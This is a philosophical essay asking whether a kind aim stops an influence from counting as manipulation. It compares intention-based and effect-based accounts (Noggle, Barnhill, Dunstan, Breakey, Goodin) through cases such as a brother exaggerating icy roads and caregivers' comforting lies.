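# Whether a Good Aim Keeps an Influence from Being Manipulation

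## What the question is, and two ways a good aim might matter

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do, believe or feel something without openly reasoning with them or forcing them. People usually use the word as a criticism. Yet parents, nurses and friends often influence others this way out of kindness, and philosophers disagree about whether the kindness keeps the influence from being manipulation or only makes it less bad.

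Suppose a man tells his sister that the roads are much icier than they are, and she stays the night instead of driving home. He might want someone to mind his children in the morning, or he might be afraid she will fall asleep at the wheel because she has been awake for twenty hours. Either way, he uses the same words and she ends up with the same false belief. We readily say that the brother who wanted a babysitter manipulated her. We hesitate to say it of the worried brother, which could mean that he did not manipulate her, or that he did and was right to. The same puzzle arises for software, since an engagement recommender (a system that chooses content to increase how long or how often people use a service) and an AI guide meant to help its user live better could use the same technique.

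### Between persuasion and coercion

Most manipulation happens in everyday life. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and is unwilling to use force. He could still guilt-trip her for preferring it, gaslight her by making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice, or nag her. He could also exaggerate the advantages of the choice he favours and play down its drawbacks, much as the brother does with the ice. But Noggle adds that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation, presumably because guilt is then the right thing to feel.

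Writers on free will also use "manipulation" for far more drastic interference, such as scientists steering a man through a chip in his brain. The puzzle about good aims concerns ordinary manipulation.

Philosophers usually place ordinary manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives simple examples of persuasion and coercion. A robber who tells a woman "your money or your life" is coercing her, while a charity worker who explains to her the moral reasons for helping people in need is persuading her. Both openly try to get her to hand over money, and neither manipulates her.

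We can picture the middle ground as a scale of rising pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug would be upsetting. The patient is not convinced but is intimidated, and agrees. The patient could have refused, but it would have been awkward. Nagging also fits on this scale. The icy roads case does not, because the brother misleads his sister without pressuring her. So we can add a second scale, from honest persuasion to outright lying. Shlomo Cohen's chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) likewise places manipulation beside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and concludes that no good theory reduces it to any one of them or a combination of them.

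Many influences that fall between persuasion and coercion are harmless. A man who wears cologne on a date isn't giving his date reasons to like him, but Todd expects that many people would be reluctant to call him a manipulator. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking can move people who learn nothing new from them, and they are not obviously manipulative either. Both are non-rational influences, meaning that they work by some means other than giving reasons. So an influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion may or may not be manipulation.

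### Two questions, and one excuse that can answer either

Noggle separates two questions that a theory of manipulation has to answer. The identification question is whether a given influence is manipulation. The evaluation question is whether, and why, a given case of manipulation is wrong. An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. For example, anyone who counts every influence except persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and who thinks manipulation is wrong no matter what is at stake, has to condemn wearing cologne as well as gaslighting.

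"It was for her own good" can answer either question. As an answer to the identification question, it means that the worried brother was looking after his sister, and that looking after people is not manipulating them. As an answer to the evaluation question, it means that he manipulated her but had a good enough reason. People seldom make clear which they mean when they say it.

The ambiguity shows up in research on dementia care, where a truthful answer to a repeated question can cause fresh distress each time. Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone thought it unacceptable to lie deliberately with the intention to deceive, but a "good lie" or "white lie" was all right in certain circumstances. Perhaps the participants meant that a good lie is still a lie and that kindness excuses it.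 Or perhaps they thought a good lie was not an attempt to deceive, although it is hard to see how a falsehood could comfort anyone who did not believe it.

The answer that changes the label warrants some caution. In *Mass manipulation* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), a review of a book by the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Assaf Sharon, Michael Ignatieff remarks that people want to think of persuasion as what their own side does and of manipulation as the other side's tactic. He is writing about politics, but a well-meaning influencer faces the same temptation. This does not prove the new label wrong, but it is a reason to want a test that gives the same result whether or not one sympathises with the influencer.

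### What hangs on the answer

An act can be wrong in more and less stubborn ways:

- An absolutely wrong act is wrong all things considered, whatever the consequences of not doing it.
- A pro tanto wrong act always has something against it, which other considerations may outweigh.
- A presumptively wrong act (the literature often says *prima facie*) is wrong unless something about the situation cancels the presumption, and then nothing is wrong with it.

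Writers use "prima facie wrong" in slightly different senses. Todd calls manipulation prima facie wrong, meaning that a person needs an excuse or a justification for it, which they don't need for taking a walk.

Noggle tests these views on an extreme case. Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving acted wrongly, which few people will accept. If it is pro tanto wrong, he acted rightly on balance but should have used a cleaner method if one was available. If the emergency cancels the presumption that manipulation is wrong, he had no moral reason to prefer a cleaner method. Marcia Baron defends a mixed view, on which some manipulation, such as misdirection in a game, is not wrong at all and the rest is pro tanto wrong.

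In a gentler case, closer to the brother's, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Noggle finds it plausible both that Irving did nothing wrong on balance and that it would have been better to help her some other way.

That leftover reason is the main practical difference between the two answers. If Irving's kindness means that he did not manipulate Tonya, he has no reason of this sort to change his methods. If he was justified in manipulating her, but manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he should keep looking for an honest method, and he may no longer be justified once he finds one. The worried brother could have told his sister that she looked too tired to drive. If what he did was manipulation, his failure to try this counts against him.

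The question also matters for consent, because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon might mention the survival rate because the operation is the best option. Philosophers disagree about whether that is manipulation. If it is, the good aim might excuse the surgeon but still leave the consent defective. If the good aim keeps it from being manipulation, this objection to the consent no longer applies.

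If manipulation were wrong only because it harmed the target, then paternalistic manipulation (manipulation meant to benefit the person manipulated) could never be even pro tanto wrong when it succeeded. Noggle reports that most people find this implausible. Massimo Renzo's explanation of what is wrong in such cases is that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal has made your happiness an end, but has not treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

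Others see less wrong with manipulation. Sarah Buss argues that it leaves people able to choose for themselves and that much of it is benign or even valuable, as in courtship. Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, because much of it smooths over awkwardness between people. On such views, the brother may have manipulated his sister and still owe her nothing.

### Why not define manipulation as wrong

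Allen Wood argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful homicide. Such a definition would settle both questions at once, but Wood thinks moral argument should point to objective facts about a situation that give reasons for condemning or approving it, and that words like "manipulation" are most useful when they refer to such facts.

The case of the worried brother shows the problem with the tidy definition. Under that definition, anyone who decides that he did right must also say that he did not manipulate his sister, and nobody can tell whether he manipulated her without first deciding whether he did right. If a good aim justified what he did, that alone would mean it wasn't manipulation. We also couldn't use "he manipulated her" as a reason to think he had something to justify, because it would already mean that he did wrong.

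Theorists disagree about how neutral the word "manipulation" should be. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, writes that a theorist can treat manipulation's bad name as a fact that a theory must explain, as Baron does, or use the word purely as description and do the moral analysis afterwards, as Wood does. These approaches are fairly close. Wood objects to definitions that build in the moral verdict, but a definition that ties manipulation to deception, for example, can help explain the bad name and still leave open whether a particular deception was justified.

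On Wood's account, the influencer's aim matters very little. In *Manipulation*, a review of the collection that contains Wood's chapter, Harrison (2015) says that Wood looks at what happens to the victim's freedom, so there can be manipulation without a manipulator. If so, a good aim could hardly be what stops an influence from being manipulation, since no one need have an aim. Harrison doubts that the agent matters so little. A barking dog and a person making threats may both force someone to cross the road, but only the person's threats can wrong them.

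### The final aim and the immediate aim

The word "aim" covers two things, and a nurse who lies to calm a patient has both. *Care That Matters*, a 2026 study of dementia care, includes an observed case in which a confused resident had dressed up and wanted to leave the nursing home. She asked where her husband was and was told he was at the cottage with her son, though he had died several years before. According to *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, many professional care staff admit to telling such lies, even where that breaches their codes of practice.

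The final aim is what the influencer ultimately wants to bring about, here the resident's peace of mind. The immediate aim is the belief, desire or emotion the influencer tries to produce as a means to this, here the belief that her husband is alive and at the cottage. A relative who just did not want to spend the afternoon comforting her could tell the same story. The final aim would then be selfish, but the immediate aim and the technique (the means of influence, described without its purpose) would be the same. So if one person says the nurse meant well and another says she was trying to deceive, both may be right.

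Knowing that someone used a false belief to pursue a kind final aim does not settle the identification question. In *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, Stokke considers a doctor who lies about the extent of an illness so that the patient will not become severely depressed. The doctor deceives the patient, but Stokke finds it less clear that the doctor manipulates her. A second doctor tells a patient that she will almost certainly go blind unless she gets more sleep and exercise, knowing that the risk is minuscule. Stokke thinks this doctor is arguably manipulating the patient. Both doctors want to help and both try to plant a false belief, but the second doctor lies to change what the patient does. The nursing-home case resembles both, because the resident was upset and was also about to walk out.

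The final aim also should not be inferred from the outcome. Patricia Greenspan gives Tom Sawyer as an example of what might pass for benign manipulation. Tom pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence to get his friends to do it for him, and they even pay for the privilege. His aim is thoroughly selfish, but nobody is harmed.

### The available tests

Whether a good aim can keep an influence from being manipulation depends on what makes something manipulation. On an intention-based account, that depends on what the influencer is trying to do to the person's mind. In Noggle's version, the influencer tries to make beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals they should meet. On an effect-based account, it depends partly on what the influence does to the person or their interests. On a process-based account, it depends on how the influence works, for instance whether it stays hidden. Michael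 Klenk instead thinks a manipulator is careless about whether the chosen method shows the person any reasons. Cohen, like Felicia Ackerman before him, thinks no single condition settles the matter, so one has to judge by how many of the typical signs of manipulation a case shows and how strongly.

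## Testing by intention: is the influencer trying to lead the person astray?

To test an influence by its intention, we first have to know what manipulators intend. Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), looks for the answer in eight cases that seem to have little in common. A swindler pretends to be a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her life savings. A charity raises money for a good cause without mentioning how much goes on overheads and large salaries. An advertiser suggests, without lying outright, that a car will make its owner young and sexy. In the wilderness, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. A grown man sulks until his friend gives in. The students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, so the story goes, paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. In the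 other two cases, from Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful and works on his jealousy until he murders her.

Noggle suggests that in each of these cases someone is trying to lead another person astray. Deception cannot be the common feature, because Satan tells Christ nothing false and the sulker's friend already knew that he was upset. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls Noggle's account the most influential account of manipulation, but he rejects it. On this account, a good aim can keep an influence from being manipulation, but only if it is the right kind of aim.

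### Three levers and their ideals

Noggle compares the manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings that people try to reach in their own case. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, or further short, since hardly anyone meets them to begin with. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so Satan acted manipulatively when he tempted Christ, even though Christ resisted. Noggle excludes merely restricting someone's options, which he thinks is more like herding cattle than riding a horse.

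One of Noggle's ideals is that beliefs should be true, so lying to someone is manipulative. Another is that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to their situation. This second ideal covers manipulators who never say anything false. They may offer a red herring, bury the important facts under trivial ones, or leave something out, as the charity does. Iago drops hints until Othello takes a misplaced handkerchief, which he would normally have ignored, as evidence of an affair.

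Desires should follow a person's beliefs about what he has most reason to do. Satan wants Christ's hunger to override Christ's judgment that he should keep fasting. Skinner's students made him want to stand near the door without giving him any reason to stand there.

Emotions should fit the facts. Othello's jealousy does not, because Desdemona has been faithful. A person can also react to real facts with the wrong emotion. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her instead.

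Emotions also direct attention, as fear does when a tornado is coming, and ideally they make a thing stand out only as much as it matters. Sulking can exploit this. For example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel wants Chinese food, so he sulks. Gretel already knows what he wants. He is using her sympathy to try to make his preference count for more than he knows it should, not to inform her of anything.

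Some pressure is harder to fit into Noggle's theory. Klenk imagines a husband who threatens to hurt himself if his wife doesn't eat the food he has cooked. She may give in without any false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has since widened his theory into a "Mistake Account" meant to cover pressure as well.

Claudia Mills had published a similar account in 1995. On her definition, a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. The two definitions give much the same result for Iago's insinuations. But Skinner's students didn't offer him any reasons, and Noggle thinks such manipulators are so frustrating to deal with partly because they have given up on reasons altogether. Mills and Noggle agree on the point that matters most for well-meaning influencers, which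 is that the influencer's own opinion of the reasons or mental states determines whether the influence is manipulation.

### Whose ideals count

Reasonable people disagree about whether a fact is relevant, or whether a slight calls for anger or only annoyance. So Noggle has to settle whose view of the ideals counts. He considers the objectively correct view, the target's view and the influencer's view.

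A case in one of his footnotes shows the difference. A chemist and his rival are at dinner with someone whose affection they both want. The chemist tends to ruminate about his work over dinner, which annoys this person. So the rival mentions a new finding in the chemist's field, knowing it will start him ruminating. The chemist may think the news highly relevant and be grateful for it. If so, the rival has not led him astray by the chemist's own standards. But the rival thinks the dinner matters most for the chemist just then, and wants to distract him from it.

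Noggle judges by the influencer's view, so on his account the rival acts manipulatively. He finds the objective standard unpromising because nobody has a procedure for working out what is relevant, and because there may be no objective fact about which emotion is appropriate. He also gives two arguments for the influencer's standard.

One argument for testing by intention draws a parallel with lying. People lie when they assert something they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. If the roads froze over while the brother was exaggerating the ice to his sister, he would have told her the truth by accident, but he would still have tried to deceive her. An objective standard might count an honest mistake about the ice as manipulation but not his lie. Noggle finds such results hard to accept. He also thinks that if we judge lies by what the liar believes, we should, for symmetry,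 treat the manipulation of desires and emotions the same way.

The other argument is that people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule. An influencer may not know what is really relevant or what the other person thinks is relevant. Under either of the other standards, people would therefore often manipulate without knowing it, and Noggle thinks it makes little sense to forbid them to do something they cannot recognise. Under the influencer's standard, the influencer is always in a position to know whether they are manipulating.

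This second argument is the weaker one. A driver who never looked at the speedometer can still break the speed limit. People also don't always know their own intentions, as later writers on unconscious and reckless manipulators point out. The parallel with lying is more convincing, at least as an account of what the influencer does. It doesn't cover everything that can go wrong for the target, since a sister who stays the night because of an honest mistake is just as misinformed as one who stays because of a lie. Noggle accepts this limit and takes acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as the basic notion.

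Not all philosophers agree with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna defends the objective standard, while Anne Barnhill suggests that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

The influencer's standard is also hard to apply. If Smith makes Jones very angry, we can't tell whether Smith acted manipulatively until we know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be and already is, and what effect Smith expects to have on him. We seldom know such things except about people close to us. Noggle concludes that encouraging people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts would be better than setting up a system of blame or punishment. That advice doesn't help much in judging a stranger, and it may help even less with software. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that in many cases of algorithmic curation, where software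 selects the posts and advertisements people see, nobody can identify a manipulative intention or attitude.

### One technique, two directions

Noggle addresses good aims most directly when he discusses influences that are not manipulative. He writes that "the very same activity" could be brainwashing or behaviour therapy, depending on which way the influencer means to move the other person. It could also be playing on the emotions or moral persuasion, and it could be throwing someone off the trail with red herrings or reminding them of important facts. The influence is manipulative if the influencer intends to move the person away from what the influencer takes to be ideal for that person.

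Suppose a patient believes he has every reason to stop drinking but still wants a drink, and his therapist conditions him until his desires match what he already believes. Her influence is non-rational because she gives him no new reasons. But she is trying to bring his desires closer to the ideal, so Noggle counts it as therapy rather than manipulation. If a brewer used the same conditioning to strengthen the man's craving, knowing he thought he should stop, that would be manipulation.

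The same test applies to emotional appeals. Noggle imagines someone reminding him of starving children in Rwanda and describing their plight in vivid detail. The speaker wants him to feel sad enough to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it morally deserves. Noggle says this surely isn't manipulation, although it may be non-rational. A fundraiser could use the same description to make a poor man feel so guilty that he hands over his rent money. If she thought that much guilt was out of proportion, she would be manipulating him, even though the description is true.

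Noggle calls the benign cases "non-rational counselling" and uses them to argue against defining manipulation by a list of techniques. Such a definition would make every use of a listed technique manipulative, and we would lose the ordinary distinction between brainwashing and therapy. He doesn't think it helps to add that manipulation happens without the person's awareness, because people can be well aware that someone is tempting them or playing on their feelings.

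The account also clearly implies that the graphic pictures on cigarette packets are not manipulative, because they shock people into attending to something true and relevant. Dunstan (2023) points out in *Manipulation and Influence* that the harm from smoking usually comes years later, so young smokers can easily ignore it.

Counselling can be open to criticism even when it isn't manipulative. Noggle says that a counsellor may be pushy or cruel, or may not respect our right to reject the advice. A friend who shows a smoker pictures of diseased lungs at every meal may not be manipulating him, but the smoker still has reason to complain.

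### How much this concedes to benevolence

Under Noggle's test, a well-meaning person can still manipulate someone. The test depends on the influencer's immediate aim, and on whether the influencer thinks that achieving it would bring the person closer to the ideals or take the person further from them. The therapist passes because she thinks that her patient's new desires are better than his old ones, in the sense that they agree with his own judgment. Her wish to see him healthy doesn't exempt her, because it is a final aim.

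The brother who exaggerates the ice fails the test because he is trying to give his sister a belief that he thinks is false. It makes no difference whether he wants a babysitter or is worried about her.

Now suppose he drops the story about the ice and tells her how tired she looks. He describes what happens when drivers nod off, in enough detail to frighten her. If he thinks she has been awake long enough to justify that fear, he is counselling her. If he exaggerates until she is more frightened than he thinks the danger justifies, he is manipulating her again, though in both cases he wants her to get home alive.

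Noggle acknowledges in a footnote that someone may kindly manipulate a person into a non-ideal state as a step toward an ideal one. Noggle calls this "benevolent or paternalistic instrumental manipulation" and says that it might sometimes be the only way to get the person to the ideal state. Whether it is permissible depends, among other things, on how important the final state is and how far the intermediate state falls short. So in these cases the influence is still manipulation, and the good aim bears only on how to evaluate it.

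Dunstan gives the example of a friend who smokes heavily and believes in conspiracy theories. To get him to quit, Dunstan might tell him that nicotine is a government drug that makes people more susceptible to mind control. The friend gives up smoking and is healthier for it. Dunstan has still manipulated him, because Dunstan doesn't believe the story.

Noggle thinks the intermediate state matters even if the person ends up better off, because the ideals are goals that people have simply as rational and moral agents. Such agents try to believe what is true, to act on what they judge best, and to care about things in proportion. Working against these goals treats someone as less than a person, and Noggle thinks this always counts against an action, though not always decisively. The conspiracy theorist wanted to know the truth about nicotine as well as to be healthy, and his friend worked against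 the first goal to serve the second.

A kind liar might try to avoid the charge of manipulation by redefining the ideal. The nurse who tells a confused resident that her dead husband is at the cottage could say that a comforting belief is better than a true one for a woman in this condition. If influencers could set the ideals however they liked, neither the nurse nor most other people who lie out of kindness would count as manipulating anyone.

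Dunstan discusses this loophole using an imaginary seducer, Casanova, who thinks the ideal belief is whichever one makes a person more attractive to whoever they are pursuing. He adopts Marxism for one lover and traditional family values for the next, and would talk a friend into a religion to help the friend win a devout woman. Dunstan replies that the standards are objective. Everyone's beliefs should be true and everyone's emotions should be appropriate. Influencers' opinions count only on what is true or appropriate in the case at hand.

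This seems the right way to read Noggle too, since he says that rational agents as such aim at true beliefs. It closes the loophole for the nurse, who knows the husband is dead. It leaves more room for kindness with emotions, because Dunstan allows that we can think an emotion appropriate for one person but not another. If the nurse plays the resident a favourite song because she thinks there is nothing to panic about, she calms the resident without trying to lead her astray.

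A further difficulty is what a manipulator has to intend. Klenk asks whether the aim must be to give someone a faulty mental state, or just to give them a particular state, which happens to be faulty. The worried brother doesn't want his sister to be wrong. He would be happy for the roads to be as icy as he says, provided that she stayed off them. If manipulators had to want the error itself, almost all paternalistic manipulation, and much of the selfish kind, would no longer count as manipulation. The parallel with lying suggests that the second reading is more sensible, since trying to make someone believe something you think is false is enough for lying, whether or not you want them to be wrong.

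This reading settles the brother's case but not Klenk's own example, in which the manager of a school cafeteria displays the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation but that Noggle's account cannot explain why, because the manager wants the pupils to eat better and at most accepts poor reasoning as a side effect. But that depends on what the manager believes. He may think that pupils pay too little attention to healthy food and that the new display corrects this, in which case Noggle would not call him manipulative. Or he may think that being at eye level is no reason to choose a food, and be counting on the pupils to choose as though it were. Then their poor reasoning looks more like his means than a side effect. If he has never thought about it, Noggle's test gives no clear answer.

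The test can also clear selfish influencers of manipulation. If the brother who wants a babysitter truthfully tells his sister that the roads are icy, because he knows this will keep her there, he is not trying to lead her astray. Klenk describes a politician who wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it at all. He considers this manipulation, and a counterexample to Noggle because the voters respond sensibly to good arguments. Some theorists would object to her conduct too. Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion, for instance, rule out appeals to reasons that the speaker does not accept. On Noggle's account, she may be a hypocrite and may be deceiving voters about herself, but she doesn't manipulate them with her arguments. This position is consistent and reasonable, since a kind final aim doesn't turn a lie into counselling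 either.

### Sincere people with bad beliefs

An influencer whose views are badly mistaken can also pass the test. Noggle considers a racist who stirs up racial fears that he himself thinks are justified. The racist is trying to give people what he takes to be the right attitude, so he does not act manipulatively. But Noggle says the sincere racist might even be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist, because the sincere one holds these pernicious beliefs.

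Noggle says much the same about sulking. Hansel knows that it is Gretel's turn to choose, but many children who sulk, and some adults, honestly think that their troubles matter more than anyone else's. He argues that accusing them of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing people of lying when they say what they mistakenly believe. Racism and selfishness are different vices from manipulation and call for different responses. We need to refute racism, while with a selfish person we might try to arouse some sympathy for others.

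Many readers will accept this about the racist, perhaps because they already have a harsher word for him. The advertiser is a harder case. The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested to Noggle that an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion might be sincere and still manipulative. Noggle replied that a sincere advertiser, "if any such there be", isn't manipulating, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying.

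It takes a lot to be sincere in the way Noggle requires. An advertiser may believe that a car is excellent value and that buyers will be glad they bought it, but if the advertisement works by suggesting that the car will make them sexy, the advertiser has to believe that too. Well-meaning influencers are often so sure that the result will be good for someone that they don't notice they disbelieve what they are saying to bring it about.

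Dunstan calls the general difficulty the "sincere manipulator problem". In one of his examples, a television preacher warns that the end of the world is near and, on the same programme, sells food rations, shelters and weapons for surviving it. If she believes what she preaches, she is trying to tell her followers the truth. In another, taken from Hanna, a cult leader recruits with the usual cult tactics and sincerely believes that they help recruits see the truth and decide wisely. Hanna thinks the leader's sincerity does not rule out manipulation, and takes this as a reason to adopt objective standards.

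The preacher's case is hard partly because we can't be sure what she intends. She has been announcing the end for ten years and has become quite wealthy. Dunstan says we can treat conduct like this as evidence of intention, much as we would doubt a man who denied being racist but avoided people of other races. So we don't have to take an influencer's word about her intentions. But this only helps with people who are pretending, and doesn't resolve the case of a sincere preacher.

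Dunstan has a different reply to the case of the cult leader, arguing that nobody can knowingly use certain techniques without manipulating. His main example is love bombing, in which members of a group shower a newcomer with affection to win trust quickly, then stop once the person has committed. The affection is exaggerated, so anyone who organises it intends to deceive recruits about how much people care for them. The leader may think this will help them see a greater truth, but Dunstan says making someone fall short of one ideal is enough for manipulation, even if it brings them closer to another.

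This works against the cult leader as described, because he is sincere only about the truth he is leading people to, just as the worried brother is sincere about getting his sister home alive. But it doesn't show that any technique is manipulative in itself. Apart from its purpose, love bombing is giving strangers a great deal of attention and affection, which unusually warm people could do honestly. Dunstan says that if the affection were genuine it wouldn't be love bombing, so insincerity is part of his definition. He treats conditioning in the same way, defining it as giving someone a desire without a corresponding belief. Noggle's therapist conditions her patient to want what he already believes he should want, so either she isn't conditioning him in Dunstan's sense or Dunstan has to call her a manipulator. A cult leader who used only genuine affection and arguments he thought were sound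 would still pass Noggle's test, whatever happened to the recruits.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks Noggle's account is ambiguous about such people because it doesn't make clear whether influencers must try to put themselves in the other person's place before deciding what is ideal for that person. Werner argues that a theory centred on the influencer must take into account whether the influencer's beliefs about this are valid, and proposes requiring influencers to identify with the people they influence.

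Under a requirement like this, it would no longer be enough for the sincere cult leader to be certain what his recruits should feel and believe. He would also have to have tried to see their lives from their side. The same would apply to many kind people, who can be very sure what is good for someone they have hardly listened to. The requirement would weaken the parallel with lying, because people who speak honestly aren't lying, however little thought they have given to the matter. But it would save much of Noggle's second argument, because the cult leader can tell whether he has ever tried to imagine being one of the recruits, even if he can't tell whether his beliefs about them are correct.

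### A true conclusion and a hidden fact

Even someone who sincerely argues for a conclusion may keep something back. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. The facts are true, but she thinks that they would mislead him, so she deliberately avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

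1. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something.
2. She believes that it is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of correct information that she suspects Bob would take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because she is worried that it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The conditions exclude many ordinary omissions. Anna isn't manipulating Bob if she runs out of time, or if she leaves out a distraction to improve the discussion and isn't trying to win. Plausibly, she also isn't manipulating him if she knows he has already heard the facts. The fifth condition excludes lawyers and salespeople, whom we expect to give one side of the story. It doesn't exclude a car salesman advising his best friend, because the friend might reasonably expect him to be frank.

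On Noggle's account, whether Anna is manipulating Bob depends on why she thinks the facts would mislead him. If she thinks they are irrelevant to the question, she is keeping his attention on what matters by leaving them out, and Noggle would not count this as manipulation. He would count it as manipulation if she thinks the facts are relevant but that Bob would give them too much weight, because she is then withholding facts she considers relevant, as the charity did. Bob would hear the same arguments in both cases.

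Breakey counts both as manipulation. He objects that Anna has taken over a judgment that belongs to Bob. She presents herself as frank, and her strategy would fail if he knew about it, so he can't have agreed to it. She steers his reasoning without his knowledge when she could have told him the facts and explained why she thinks they don't matter. If he had disagreed, she might have learned something. Although Bob may end up with a true belief, he doesn't know the full case for it. When he learns the missing facts, he may well give up the belief and stop trusting Anna.

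This is a gap in the intention test. Anna can want Bob to believe the truth, and think that her arguments are good and the facts she leaves out are irrelevant, but Bob may still feel manipulated when he learns of the omission. Noggle could reply, as he did about the pushy counsellor, that Anna was high-handed, which is a different fault. But it seems more natural to call Anna manipulative than to call the sincere racist manipulative, since she knows that Bob would want to hear the facts and relies on his not knowing that she left them out.

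Breakey thinks that good consequences could justify rational manipulation only in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases. He mentions doctors as a case where it may be unclear what people should expect. A doctor trying to persuade a patient to accept a treatment for the patient's own good can reasonably focus on the medical evidence and leave other things out. But the doctor also needs the patient's informed consent, so the patient may expect to hear anything the doctor thinks the patient would find relevant, even if the doctor doesn't think it should affect the decision.

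## Testing by effect: does benefit to the person exempt the influence?

Noggle's test depends only on what the influencer is trying to do, so it gives the same result whatever happens to the other person. If the worried brother lies about the ice, he acts manipulatively whether his sister sleeps soundly in the spare room or falls down his stairs and breaks her wrist. He may feel that this misses his point. When he says it was for her own good, he means that she was better off staying, not that the lie was good for her beliefs.

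Several philosophers define manipulation partly by reference to the person influenced. Anne Barnhill considers the person's self-interest, Robert Goodin the person's will, and Jason Hanna the quality of the person's deliberation. These can conflict, since people often get what is good for them against their will and can end up better off after reasoning very badly. There are also different ways to count benefit. An influencer may intend to benefit someone, may actually do so, or may use a kind of influence that usually does. Influence can fail to help despite a kind aim, or help despite a selfish one, so a brother who appeals to his sister's good has to say which kind of benefit he means.

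### Barnhill's clause about self-interest

Like Noggle, Barnhill thinks that a manipulated person falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion. In a 2014 chapter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she adds that the person falls short "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely not to be in her interest in the present context.

One of Barnhill's cases, which Dunstan discusses at length, suggests why she wants this clause. A president's political adviser thinks that re-election would be best for him, but worries that he isn't motivated enough. He went to Yale and feels intense malice towards Princeton graduates, so the adviser reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. Malice over a university is not a fitting emotion, but it gets him campaigning, which is in his interest, and Barnhill does not think the adviser has manipulated him.

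Neither "typically" nor "likely" refers to what the influencer wants or to how things turn out. Suppose the malice would normally help a politician, but this one loses his temper in a debate and then loses the election. The adviser still hasn't manipulated him, and neither has a disloyal speechwriter who gives him the same reminder hoping he will lose his temper.

Klenk and Dunstan both take Barnhill to mean that manipulation has to go against the person's self-interest. On that reading, nobody can manipulate a person and succeed in doing them good. Her wording is weaker and requires only that manipulation be the kind of thing that usually goes against self-interest, so paternalistic manipulation can still do good on a particular occasion. In a later chapter, *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation* (2022), Barnhill cites her earlier work as recognising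 that we can manipulate people for their own good, so the weaker reading is probably right.

The weaker reading is hard to apply, though. A false belief about the state of the roads is typically bad for a driver, but it may well benefit one who has been awake for twenty hours. Barnhill joins her two conditions with "or". If meeting either is enough, the worried brother manipulated his sister, because false beliefs about roads typically harm people.

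But petty malice doesn't typically do people much good either. To agree with Barnhill about the president, we have to describe his state more narrowly, as the extra zeal of a competitive man in the middle of a campaign. We could then describe the sister's state just as narrowly, as an exhausted person's exaggerated fear of driving, which is usually good for people too. Barnhill's definition doesn't specify how narrow the description should be. Anyone who sympathises with the influencer will tend to choose the description on which the influence usually helps.

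Dunstan objects to the clause by changing the story so that the opponent went to some other university and the adviser lies that he went to Princeton. Believing this is just as useful to the president as before, but Dunstan says the adviser has still manipulated him, even if the lie was justified and he would later thank her for it. Dunstan thinks we reason to make rational decisions about whatever goals we have, not simply to promote our self-interest, so being useful doesn't make a false belief any better.

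Dunstan agrees that the adviser in the original story need not be manipulating the president, but for a different reason. The adviser may think such rivalries would be silly for her but appropriate for him. An adviser who thinks the malice is beneath the president and stirs it up anyway would be manipulating him on Dunstan's account but not on Barnhill's. Dunstan seems right about the lie. The true reminder is harder to judge, and it is probably the best case for letting a person's interests affect whether an influence counts as manipulation.

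### Goodin's test: against the person's will

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Goodin asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning roughly what we would presume they want. Barnhill explains that Goodin was studying manipulation as a form of political power. Political scientists usually look for power by finding a conflict and seeing who wins. A manipulator avoids the conflict, because people who don't notice the influence don't resist it.

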